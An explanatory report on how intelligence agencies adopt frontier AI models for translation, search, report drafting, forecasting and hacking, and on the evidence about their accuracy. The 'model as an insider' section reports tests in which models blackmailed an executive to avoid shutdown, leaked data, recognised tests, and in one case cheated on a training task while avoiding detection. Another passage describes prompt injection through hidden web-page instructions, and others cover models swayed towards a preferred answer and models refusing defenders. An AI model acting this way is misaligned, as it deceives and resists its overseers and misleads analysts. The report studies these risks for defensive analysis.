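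The older programs do one job each. One turns speech into text, another translates the text into English, and a linguist reads the result. A frontier model can translate a conversation, summarise it and answer questions about it, so the linguist could start with the few calls that look important. The agencies have said little publicly about how much of this work frontier models now do.

The NSA still seems to be at the planning stage in using the new models to sort intercepts. David Imbordino, who heads the agency's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026 that it was looking at how AI could help it go through more material and decide what deserves a person's attention first, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). The NSA collects radar and weapons signals as well as foreign communications, and Imbordino said the volume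 had always been a problem. He expected AI to speed up evaluations that now take days or weeks.

NSA staff already have a desktop AI tool called Ask Mary, according to a press report quoted in RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026). The press report relied largely on anonymous former officials, and the NSA has not confirmed it.

The CIA had a simple form of automatic triage before chatbots became common. Algorithms monitored for important developments outside office hours and alerted analysts at home. The alerts could call an analyst in to look at something but couldn't include what it was, because that was classified. Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, described a more ambitious version in a Federal News Network webinar, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. He imagined AI agents that would sort the overnight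 reports and combine the relevant ones before the analyst had finished a morning coffee.

Accounts differ on whether the CIA has started using such agents. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), written by someone who attended an April speech by the agency's deputy director, describes agents that already scan large streams of data. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* covers the same speech but describes triage as a future use of the tools. The second account fits better with Soong's remarks, so it is safer to treat the agents as still planned.

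Models could also help officers who collect intelligence abroad. Soong said the CIA's next push was to give officers in remote or hostile places equipment that can run smaller models and AI agents with little or no connection. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, has credited technology with helping find an American airman shot down over Iran in 2026, but he did not say that AI played a part.

### Sorting satellite images

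Most software that sorts satellite images is not a frontier model. Specialists train it on labelled pictures until it can recognise particular objects, such as tanks or ships. It then marks likely examples in new pictures for a person to check. The best-known American example is Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and partly moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2023. Military staff use the results through software called the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon has since put that system under its chief digital and AI office, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals.

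In December 2023 the NGA asked companies to propose a more flexible tool, a generative model that could find things in its images in response to spoken or typed requests. An analyst could then ask for every new building near a certain port without waiting for specialists to train a program on that kind of building. Mark Munsell, the agency's director of innovation, told Bajak that existing models did not understand the basics of geography. He also said in April 2024 that the US government had modelled and labelled only about 3% of the planet, which left little material to train on. The 2023 request is not evidence that the agency now has such a model.

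There is better evidence that the NGA automates some of its reporting. Breaking Defense reported in June 2025 that the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said it was sending out intelligence products made without human hands, with a standard template that tells readers so. He did not say that frontier models made them, and simpler software, such as a program that counts ships in a harbour, could fill in a basic report.

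### Searching what an agency already holds

The CIA built the most widely shared search tool, Osiris. By 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it, according to Bajak. Osiris works with open-source intelligence, meaning information that anyone can find or buy. It writes annotated summaries and answers follow-up questions. Several companies supply the models behind it, but Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, would not name them.

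These tools often use retrieval-augmented generation, which Soong said the CIA was building into analysts' daily work. A program splits the agency's documents into short passages and turns each into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. If an analyst asks about fuel deliveries to a naval base, the program turns the question into numbers too and finds the closest passages, even if they use different words. It gives these to the model, which writes an answer from them and points to the originals.

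Retrieval lets an agency use a model on its secrets without training the model on them. John Beieler, who led AI work at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), told Bajak that nobody could remove one piece of information from a trained model and guarantee that it was gone. He was worried about Americans' personal data, but the same problem applies to secrets. If an agency trained a model on everything it knew, users might be able to extract information they weren't cleared to see. With retrieval, the secrets stay in the database, and the program can leave out any passage that a particular analyst isn't cleared to read.

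The DIA has put a language model called ChatDIA on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a top-secret network, according to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz. AFCEA describes ChatDIA as the gateway to a larger AI platform that DIA staff set out to build in 90 days. They were also connecting some older databases through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets models query other software. ChatDIA is among the clearest public examples of a language model on such a network, though ExecutiveBiz does not say how many people use it.

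The DIA also wants AI to sift tens of millions of pieces of open-source data. Eric Miller, its senior adviser on the subject, said the agency would also have to automate the release of reports, because faster sorting would produce more of them. People would still have to read the extra reports, so some of the backlog could move from the analysts to their readers.

Search tools also give hackers something new to steal, the record of what analysts searched for. On 24 November 2026, news outlets reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system that CIA and ODNI analysts use to study open-source material, according to International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*. The material was not secret, but such a record could show a rival which governments and weapons the United States was watching and which it was neglecting.

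### Drafting and checking reports

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the fullest official account of the agency's AI work in a speech on 9 April 2026. He said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The number of projects is a poor measure of how much officers use AI, since a project could be a small trial or a tool for the whole agency.

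The CIA's first AI-generated report may also be less remarkable than it sounds. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further than Defense One and reported that no human was involved. Legal Tech Monitor called the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs sources abroad. That directorate's reports mostly pass on what sources have said, and another directorate judges what the information means. If that attribution is correct, the AI probably turned raw material into a standard report without assessing what the material meant. The NGA had announced its own reports made without human hands ten months earlier, so the CIA's report was a first only within that agency.

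Ellis's plans go much further. Within two years, he said, all the CIA's analysis platforms would include AI "coworkers". They would draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, which require analysts to describe their sources, state how confident they are and consider other explanations. A program could usefully flag a draft that states no level of confidence, even without any information about the country in question.

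Ellis promised that the AI coworkers would not do the thinking for analysts. But key judgements are the main conclusions of an assessment, so a model that drafts them does at least some of the thinking. An analyst who starts from a fluent draft may look less hard for a different answer than one who starts from the evidence. Soong suggested that AI look for an analyst's blind spots and propose new hypotheses, which could have the opposite effect.

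The CIA has also reportedly spent two years developing a chatbot that imitates foreign leaders so that analysts can question it (Nover, *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*). Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the agency, expected war-gaming to be one of the best uses of generative AI. Role-play requires less of a model than forecasting does, because an answer the real leader would never give can still be useful if it makes an analyst think of a new possibility.

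Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Soong's target is for officers to spend 80% of their time thinking critically about intelligence instead of gathering it. Both are ambitions, and AI could change a lot in ten years.

### Finding intruders and spies

The NSA has said that AI helped the government find Chinese hackers inside American infrastructure, according to The Cipher Brief's *How AI Is Helping the U.S. Unravel China's Dangerous Hacking Operation*. The hackers posed as legitimate users and connected through hacked American routers, so their traffic did not look foreign. AI can detect unusual log-ins even so, such as an account opening systems its owner has never needed. Programs that detect such patterns are older and simpler than frontier models, so this case is not evidence that agencies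 need frontier models.

An agency could use similar methods to look for a spy on its own staff, for example by checking who opens files unrelated to their work. American agencies have said very little about this in public, and with good reason, since describing the method would help spies avoid it.

The NSA has a stronger reason to want the newest models for testing computer networks. In April 2026, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the agency was using Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to the model because it was so good at hacking. At the time, the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut Anthropic off in a dispute over how it could use the company's models (discussed below).

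Officials later told the New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* relayed that account and reported a speech in August 2026 in which Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to all the models on the market. He did not say which ones it already had.

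### Reorganising the CIA and NSA

The CIA has reorganised to adopt new technology faster. It turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which handles cybersecurity, data and computing for the whole agency, according to the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). The new directorate is not responsible for offensive hacking or open-source intelligence. The CIA also elevated its Center for Cyber Intelligence to a mission centre and opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships to give companies a single point of contact.

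Ratcliffe also announced a "data sprint" to make the CIA's records follow common standards. This part of the plan is less visible but may matter more to analysts, because a search tool can only find material it can access and read. A better model would do little for an analyst whose evidence sits in an old database that isn't connected to other systems.

General Joshua Rudd is planning five mission centres at the NSA, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Rudd has led both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, since March 2026. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, relied on anonymous sources to describe the plan. One former official expected the centres to be fully working by January 2027. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, gave October 2026 as the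 start date.

Matishak reported that the centres would replace existing directorates. Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), based on a Washington Post report, said it was unclear whether the centres would replace the old divisions or be added on top of them. If they are added on top, the AI centre might have to bargain with older units for people and data. The NSA's last big reorganisation, in 2016, is a discouraging precedent. Current and former officials told Matishak that it had failed and left the agency more confused.

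Cyber Command's budget is firmer evidence of a change in priorities. Matishak's separate report, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, found that the command's request for an AI programme rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027. But this money is for military hacking and network defence, and the NSA's own budget is secret.

### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

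An ordinary chatbot sends each question over the internet to a data centre. Intelligence agencies keep their classified networks separate from the internet, so to use a model on secret reports, they need a copy of it inside the network.

Agencies usually get frontier models through a cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and others run data centres for the US government that have no connection to the public internet. The developer supplies a copy of the model, and staff with security clearances install it on chips there. Soong said the CIA worked with four major cloud providers to get frontier models. In May 2024, Microsoft began offering OpenAI's GPT-4 this way for top-secret networks, though the government still had to approve it then.

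Developers sometimes also change the model. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. The company said these models were better at languages that matter for national security and less likely to refuse work with classified material. There are good reasons for a public chatbot to refuse to discuss a document marked top secret, but intelligence analysts need a model that can work with such documents.

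A system needs accreditation, a formal decision that it is secure enough, before staff can use it on a classified network. Officials check who can log in, how the system protects and records data, and what it can connect to. If satisfied, they grant an authority to operate. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* describes this process for a chatbot that handles sensitive but unclassified information. The chatbot had to meet several sets of government security rules and cannot reach any system outside its approved boundary.

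Approval for one network does not automatically cover a more secret one. DefenseScoop reported that another military chatbot, for a network that carries information up to the secret level, needed its own accreditation before staff at Indo-Pacific Command could try it. Top-secret networks have even stricter rules. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico's anonymous sources, reported that Rudd set up a task force from the NSA and Cyber Command in 2026 to study how to put models from OpenAI, Google and others on these networks safely. The NSA's AI Security Center was to provide most of the technical expertise. The NSA now calls it the SI Security Center because the Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".

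A model on an isolated network gradually goes out of date. If a foreign defence minister resigns overnight, a chatbot with internet access can look up the successor, but the isolated model will keep naming the old minister until someone copies the news onto the network. Agencies can import public information for the model to retrieve, but they cannot let it search the web freely, because a question about an obscure missile factory could itself reveal a secret. The developer also cannot repair faults remotely or watch for misuse.

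Agencies do not always have their own copy of a model. As Defense One explained, "access" can mean using a service that the company controls, or receiving a model only to test secret networks. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the government over export controls. Ellis wants the CIA to use several suppliers so that no single company can deprive it of AI, but the government's own restrictions led to this loss.

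Getting a model onto a classified network also takes time. Ratcliffe said that before 2025 the CIA took as long as 24 months on average to buy a new technology for the whole agency, and at least nine more to assess its security. It now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and it made nearly 400 in half a year. The CIA says a streamlined approval process and central checks on suppliers are meant to shorten the wait further. Soong said that in some cases new models reach users seven to ten days after release. That figure is probably for adding a model to a system the CIA has already approved, while Ratcliffe's are for buying a new system.

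The table shows how far behind each delay would leave an agency if the length of task that the best models can do keeps doubling every four months.

| Route | Delay | Task length of the newest model, compared with the one that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| CIA purchase and security assessment before 2025 | 33 months | about 300 times |
| CIA's current goal for most purchases | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for unclassified federal use, 2026 | about 1 month | 1.2 times |
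| Fastest new models at the CIA | 10 days | 1.06 times |

If a ten-day delay were normal, the CIA would keep almost all of the seven-month American lead over China. That is much more encouraging than the two-year delays of ordinary military purchasing. But Soong claimed this speed only "in some cases", and once a model is available, analysts still have to connect it to their data and learn when to trust it before it becomes part of their work.

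### Britain, Israel and China

British agencies have said less about their use of AI than American ones. In September 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wrote in the Financial Times that both agencies used generative AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and pick out important information. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute thus gives Britain, which has no frontier developer of its own, early access to American models for as long as American companies cooperate.

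The most detailed public account of an agency training its own language model concerns Israel's Unit 8200, the military's counterpart of the NSA. According to a joint investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call in March 2025, the unit used large numbers of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls and text messages to train the model. It wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it was monitoring, but ordinary models handled formal written Arabic much better than the spoken dialects in the intercepts. A former intelligence technologist described the project in a public talk, and other details came from anonymous sources. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had used it.

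Unit 8200 trained its model on private conversations. This can teach a model how people really speak, but nobody can reliably make the model forget the personal information it was trained on, which is the problem Beieler warned about. According to their public statements, the American agencies instead take a commercial model and let it search their files.

Evidence about China comes mostly from research papers and purchasing documents. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted an older version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to gather and process intelligence. In October 2025, Reuters found that DeepSeek's models appeared in a number of military tenders that year. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had also shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. This is evidence of what researchers have tried and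 what the military wants to buy, but it does not establish that Chinese intelligence officers use these models every day.

China's security agencies can get a model onto a closed network more easily than American agencies can, because they can run an open-weight model without its developer's help, and no company can withdraw it later. But the best Chinese open-weight models are still some months behind the American frontier. American agencies will keep that lead only if they install new models about as quickly as Chinese agencies do.

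## How much do the models improve intelligence work?

Intelligence agencies publish almost no measurements of how much AI improves their work. They announce how many projects they have and how fast they install models, but not whether analysts who use the models make fewer mistakes. The best evidence therefore comes from people who do similar work in the open, such as forecasters, financial analysts and staff who check suspicious emails. Models now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on many kinds of question. They also help analysts write fuller reports faster, but analysts who use them do not always reach better conclusions.

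### Forecasting contests

Forecasting is the easiest part of analysis to score, because events eventually show who was right. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities. The scorer takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, squares the result and averages over all the questions. Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that a navy will test a missile this month:

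- If the navy tests it, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25, so a confident mistake costs far more than an admission of ignorance.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, people with exceptional records over many questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). These scores are equivalent to always assigning the correct answer a probability of about 68% and 72%, respectively, so the gap was already modest. The institute projected that models would close it in late 2026.

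They seem to have done so slightly early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

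The human scores in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing AI systems with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its extrapolation gets less reliable with time and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

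A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professional forecasters, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
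| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an agency that chose a poor forecasting system would lose most of the benefit. In a separate Metaculus tournament that ended on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

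This is a rapid change. In April 2025, *AI For Strategic Warning*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. That October, the University of Virginia's *Testing Time* found that models struggled to reason about the order and timing of events, which analysts have to do constantly.

Much of the current advantage comes from speed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Specialised software also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. That gap is nearly as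 long as the American lead over China, so a country with slightly older models could make up most of the difference by building better software around them.

These contests are still easier than an intelligence analyst's job in one respect, because their questions concern public events and few of the people involved are trying to fool the forecaster. An analyst may have to predict a secret test by a foreign navy that is trying to hide it.

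Both people and AI have done badly at forecasting AI progress, which matters to any agency that tries to judge a rival's AI programme. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 the top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and that AI then solved one. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which works poorly when progress is this fast.

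### Analysts with and without AI

Studies of people at work have more mixed results. The largest is of financial analysts, who, like intelligence analysts, combine many incomplete sources into a judgement about the future. In December 2023 the data company FactSet added an AI tool, Mercury, to its platform at no extra cost. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not, before and after that date, using 46,853 report-company pairs.

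After the change, the FactSet reports drew on 26% more distinct sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis. They also came out sooner after companies announced their results. But on average their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. This decline occurred mainly among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day.

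To find out why, the researchers gave the information in the reports, along with company records and recent forecasts, to a simple statistical program. Its accuracy did not fall, even in the cases where busy analysts did worse. The information in the reports therefore seems to have been sound, but the analysts had too little time to weigh it. Other research has found that analysts forecast better with a general chatbot. Xue and colleagues suggest that a chatbot takes over routine chores, whereas Mercury gave analysts more to read.

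The study is limited because it shows which reports cited FactSet, not which analysts used Mercury, and because its data end in October 2024, so the models are old. A better model could both find conflicting evidence and sort it. Even so, the result is a warning for agencies such as the DIA that want AI to sift more material. Unless their analysts get more time, their judgements could get worse even as their reports include more information.

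AI helped more in a job with a narrow question and a definite answer. Bono (2025), a Microsoft researcher, ran a randomised trial of Microsoft's own AI agent for sorting emails that staff had reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve the agent's decision when it marked an email as malicious. For an intelligence agency, marking a real warning as harmless would be a more worrying mistake than raising a false alarm.

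The benefit also depends on the task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a field experiment in which some people used AI to answer questions about documents. Evaluators rated their answers 17% higher, and their completion time improved by 34%. On a data-analysis task, the quality of AI users' work fell by 12% and they saved no significant time. An agency that tested a model only on summaries would not learn how it affects data analysis.

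Researchers have built many systems for open-source intelligence but properly tested few of them. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 manually selected studies. Most of the work deals with collecting and analysing material, and much less of it deals with verifying material, reporting it or supporting decisions.

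They also show how much a result can depend on the test. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. A second test copied the work of threat analysts, who sort incoming reports, investigate the important ones and write up the findings. No model reached an acceptable standard on complex descriptions of hacking groups or on the quality of its reports. Newer models may do better. On this evidence, Palmieri and colleagues would let models help with collection and sorting but leave verification and reporting to people. The CIA's plan for AI that drafts key judgements goes further.

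The agencies have not published error rates for machine translation. Scores on news articles would probably overstate accuracy on intercepted calls, which are mostly dialect, slang and half-finished sentences. Because ordinary models had trouble with dialect, Israel's Unit 8200 trained its own.

### How a model can mislead an analyst

Models sometimes invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. More than 20 of the studies in Palmieri and colleagues' review mention the problem, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated. That system retrieved documents before answering, and its rate was 4% under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. If each statement in a report had a 4% chance of being false, independently of the others, a report with 20 statements would have a 56% chance of containing at least one false one.

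The main safeguard is sourcing. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which apply to all US intelligence agencies, require analysts to identify the sources behind a judgement and describe the quality of those sources. Federal News Network reported that ODNI also set rules in December 2024 for citing public and commercial information, including AI services. A citation makes an invented document easy to catch, but it helps less when the document exists and does not support the claim, because someone has to read the document to find out.

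Overconfidence is harder to detect, since a model writes equally fluent prose whether or not the evidence is good. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026) tested four leading models, which predicted all 104 matches of the tournament and reviewed each prediction afterwards. They chose the same result in 92% of matches, yet one model attributed only 36% of its wrong picks to its own error, while another attributed 86% of its own. Since their picks were nearly the same, both cannot be right, so an analyst should not rely on a model's account of its own reliability.

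American standards are meant to control overconfidence by fixing what words mean. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Analysts must also explain how much confidence they have in the evidence, and they may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. An agency could use these ranges to test a model by counting how many of the events it called likely took place. But NIU, the intelligence community's own university, found that agencies use confidence levels inconsistently because the standards never defined them. A program could therefore check that a draft states a confidence level, but not whether that level is right.

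A model may also lean towards the answer its user seems to want. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 frontier models on artificial data with a known correct conclusion, first with neutral instructions and then with pressure towards a particular answer. The models most likely to be right under neutral instructions were often the most easily swayed. An agency that bought the model with the best benchmark scores could therefore get one that is unusually likely to confirm what a minister already believes.

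Under the American rules, analysts should consider other explanations and keep political preferences out of their judgements. A model can help with the first if the analyst asks it to argue the opposite case. IARPA funds research for the intelligence agencies, and its *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* describes a research programme for software that reads a draft report and points out evidence the analyst has not considered. IARPA gives the example of Curveball, an informant who invented Iraqi mobile laboratories for biological weapons and was believed because analysts discounted or ignored the contrary evidence.

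Rivals can exploit a model by planting disinformation or instructions in material they expect it to process. A model receives the analyst's request and the collected documents as one stream of text, so it might follow a sentence hidden on a web page, such as one telling any AI to leave out a certain shipyard, as if the analyst had written it. Palmieri and colleagues cite research on poisoned databases of hacking threats and on false information in open-source communities. But developers had tested every AI agent in their review only in benign conditions, so there is little evidence of how well such agents would resist these attacks. Under US standards, analysts should consider whether a source might be part of a deception, but those who read only the model's summary may never see the odd phrasing or strange website that would have made them suspicious.

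Finally, many analysts may rely on the same model and make the same mistakes. Suppose five analysts each get one question in five wrong. If they work independently, all five will be wrong on about one question in 3,000. If they all accept drafts from one model that is wrong equally often, all five will be wrong on one question in five. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation, but it would be no better evidence than the model's draft alone.

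In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal that gives her own views, Pfaff (2026) recommends using several models alongside human judgement. The World Cup results suggest that adding models may help less than it seems to, since models from four companies mostly agreed. However, football has obvious favourites, so some of that agreement was correct, and models might differ more on an obscure question. Pfaff also wants analysts to mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe their prompts, and agencies to investigate when an AI-derived judgement turns out to be wrong. The Cipher Brief's *case for analytic tradecraft reform* would also have analysts record why they chose a particular model. Such records could show that ten reports with the same conclusion all came from one prompt.

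### The model as an insider

Another worry is that a model with access to secrets might misuse that access. In June 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email account. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) reports that most of them attempted blackmail at least some of the time, and that some leaked confidential information in other set-ups.

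The researchers designed the situation to tempt the models, so the test does not show how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. Later models also behave better in such tests. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail was close to zero. The company said models had learned the behaviour from stories about machines that resist being switched off. Training on the reasons for good conduct worked far better than training on examples of it, which did little.

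A low rate in tests is less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic has developed a method that partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview recognised tests more often than their written answers showed. In one case Mythos Preview, which the NSA has reportedly used, cheated on a training task while its internal activity was about avoiding detection. Someone reading only the model's answers might have missed this, although the translation is imperfect.

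Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, argues that agencies should treat this as a counterintelligence problem. Counterintelligence officers already deal with trusted people who misuse their access and know how to pass the checks meant to catch them. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while selling CIA secrets to Moscow. Kim Philby ran MI6's anti-Soviet section while working for the Soviet Union, so he could both betray his service's secrets and influence what it believed about its main enemy.

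Graves considers Philby the closest comparison, because a model that selects and summarises reports also influences what an agency believes. The model can do harm without a motive. On an isolated network it has few ways to send secrets out, but it can still leave an important report out of every summary. One model may serve thousands of analysts, so it could have a wider influence than Philby had as one man. The developer cannot monitor a model on a classified network, so the agency has to.

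Graves proposes that specialist officers record which data each model can reach and which reports it has helped to write, and that they recheck models periodically, as agencies do with staff who hold security clearances. If a model proved unreliable, the agency would then know which judgements to review. Repairing the model would not undo a decision that a president had already based on its assessment. Models are in some ways easier to investigate than people, since an agency can copy one and test it thousands of times. She gives no example of a model that has slanted real intelligence, so the danger has so far only been inferred from tests.

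### Better reports and better decisions

Better forecasts could give governments more warning. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. If models helped every analyst forecast that well, a government might have eight more months to prepare for a crisis.

Those months are useful only if the forecast changes what the government does. Suppose evacuating an embassy causes a loss of 1 unit and leaving the staff there during an attack causes a loss of 10. The government should evacuate whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%. A model that corrects the estimate from 40% to 60% makes the forecast much more accurate but doesn't change the decision, while a correction from 5% to 15% could save lives. Agencies would therefore gain most from accuracy near the point where a decision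 changes, which an average Brier score does not measure.

Policymakers also tend to ask conditional questions, such as whether a rival would back down if they sent a fleet. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted in 2026 thought models were still behind the best people. Long-range forecasts are mostly untested because checking them takes decades.

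Governments can also have the right information and fail to use it. In 1973 Israel had several reports that Egypt and Syria were preparing for war. Its intelligence officers discounted them because they assumed that Egypt would not attack before it had air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. A model that presented the same reports faster would not have helped if it ranked them by the same assumptions. It might have helped if someone had asked it what the evidence would look like if those assumptions were false. Evidence that Curveball was lying did not reach policymakers, and better analysis would not have helped them unless they received it. Policymakers may also fail to act on reports they do receive. In Xue and colleagues' study, investors traded 21% less in response to the AI-assisted reports, perhaps because longer reports with mixed signals were harder to use.

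Analysis cannot uncover every secret. A ruler who has told nobody about a plan to invade leaves little evidence of it, and if the ruler has not yet decided, there is no decision to discover. A model can still make a valuable estimate of what the ruler will probably do, based on past behaviour and the position of the troops. But the ruler may change course on learning that others expect an attack.

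Knowing more about a rival can make a government less cautious. Pruet and colleagues point out that good information can encourage a state to start a war it now expects to win, although poor information can also lead a state to strike first because it fears an attack. They also worry that if AI shortens the time governments have to decide, crises could escalate before anyone has checked the models' output.

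## What do frontier models change in hacking and code-breaking?

Hacking is the clearest test so far of whether a lead in AI gives a state an advantage, because it is clear whether a model has broken into a network. American models improved so quickly at hacking in 2026 that two passed a test whose designers had expected no model to pass that year. In the same week, the US government warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

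### Why finding flaws helps both sides

Large programs contain many mistakes, including some that let an outsider read data or take control. Someone who finds such a flaw can report it so the maker can fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break in. Finding flaws takes the same work for either purpose. An agency such as the NSA, which defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, has reasons to report some flaws and keep others secret.

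Suppose defenders use a good model to find and fix 80% of the flaws in a program. A spy who relies on one flaw then has a 20% chance that it still works. If the break-in needs three flaws in a row, the chance is below 1%. But a spy who knows ten flaws, any one of which would be enough, still has an 89% chance of getting in. Defenders therefore gain most when they find nearly all the flaws before spies do.

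Defenders also have more to do after the search for flaws. The maker has to write a fix, and every customer has to install it, which is impossible on some old equipment. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI will not strengthen defence automatically, because defenders must also decide which flaws matter and deal with them.

### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

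Anthropic tried to give defenders that head start in April 2026 by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic, which sells the model, says the makers of Firefox used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025. The figure does not show how serious the bugs were, but such a large increase is hard to explain without the model.

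Some people in China saw the release as a threat. Anthropic quoted a Chinese security analyst who compared the model to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" facing people who were still sharpening their swords. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. This argument helps Anthropic make its case for export controls, but the first developer to build such a model, or its government, does decide who can use it in the early months.

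OpenAI faced the same choice in August. Under its own rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can attack well-defended systems in new ways given only a general goal, or produce working attacks on many such systems without human help. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached that level. It delayed Astra's release and, days later, gave vetted defenders a version of an older model that refuses fewer requests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. Many defenders had found that frontier models refused to help them. Safeguards against hackers also hinder defenders because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whoever sends it.

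### The UK institute's tests

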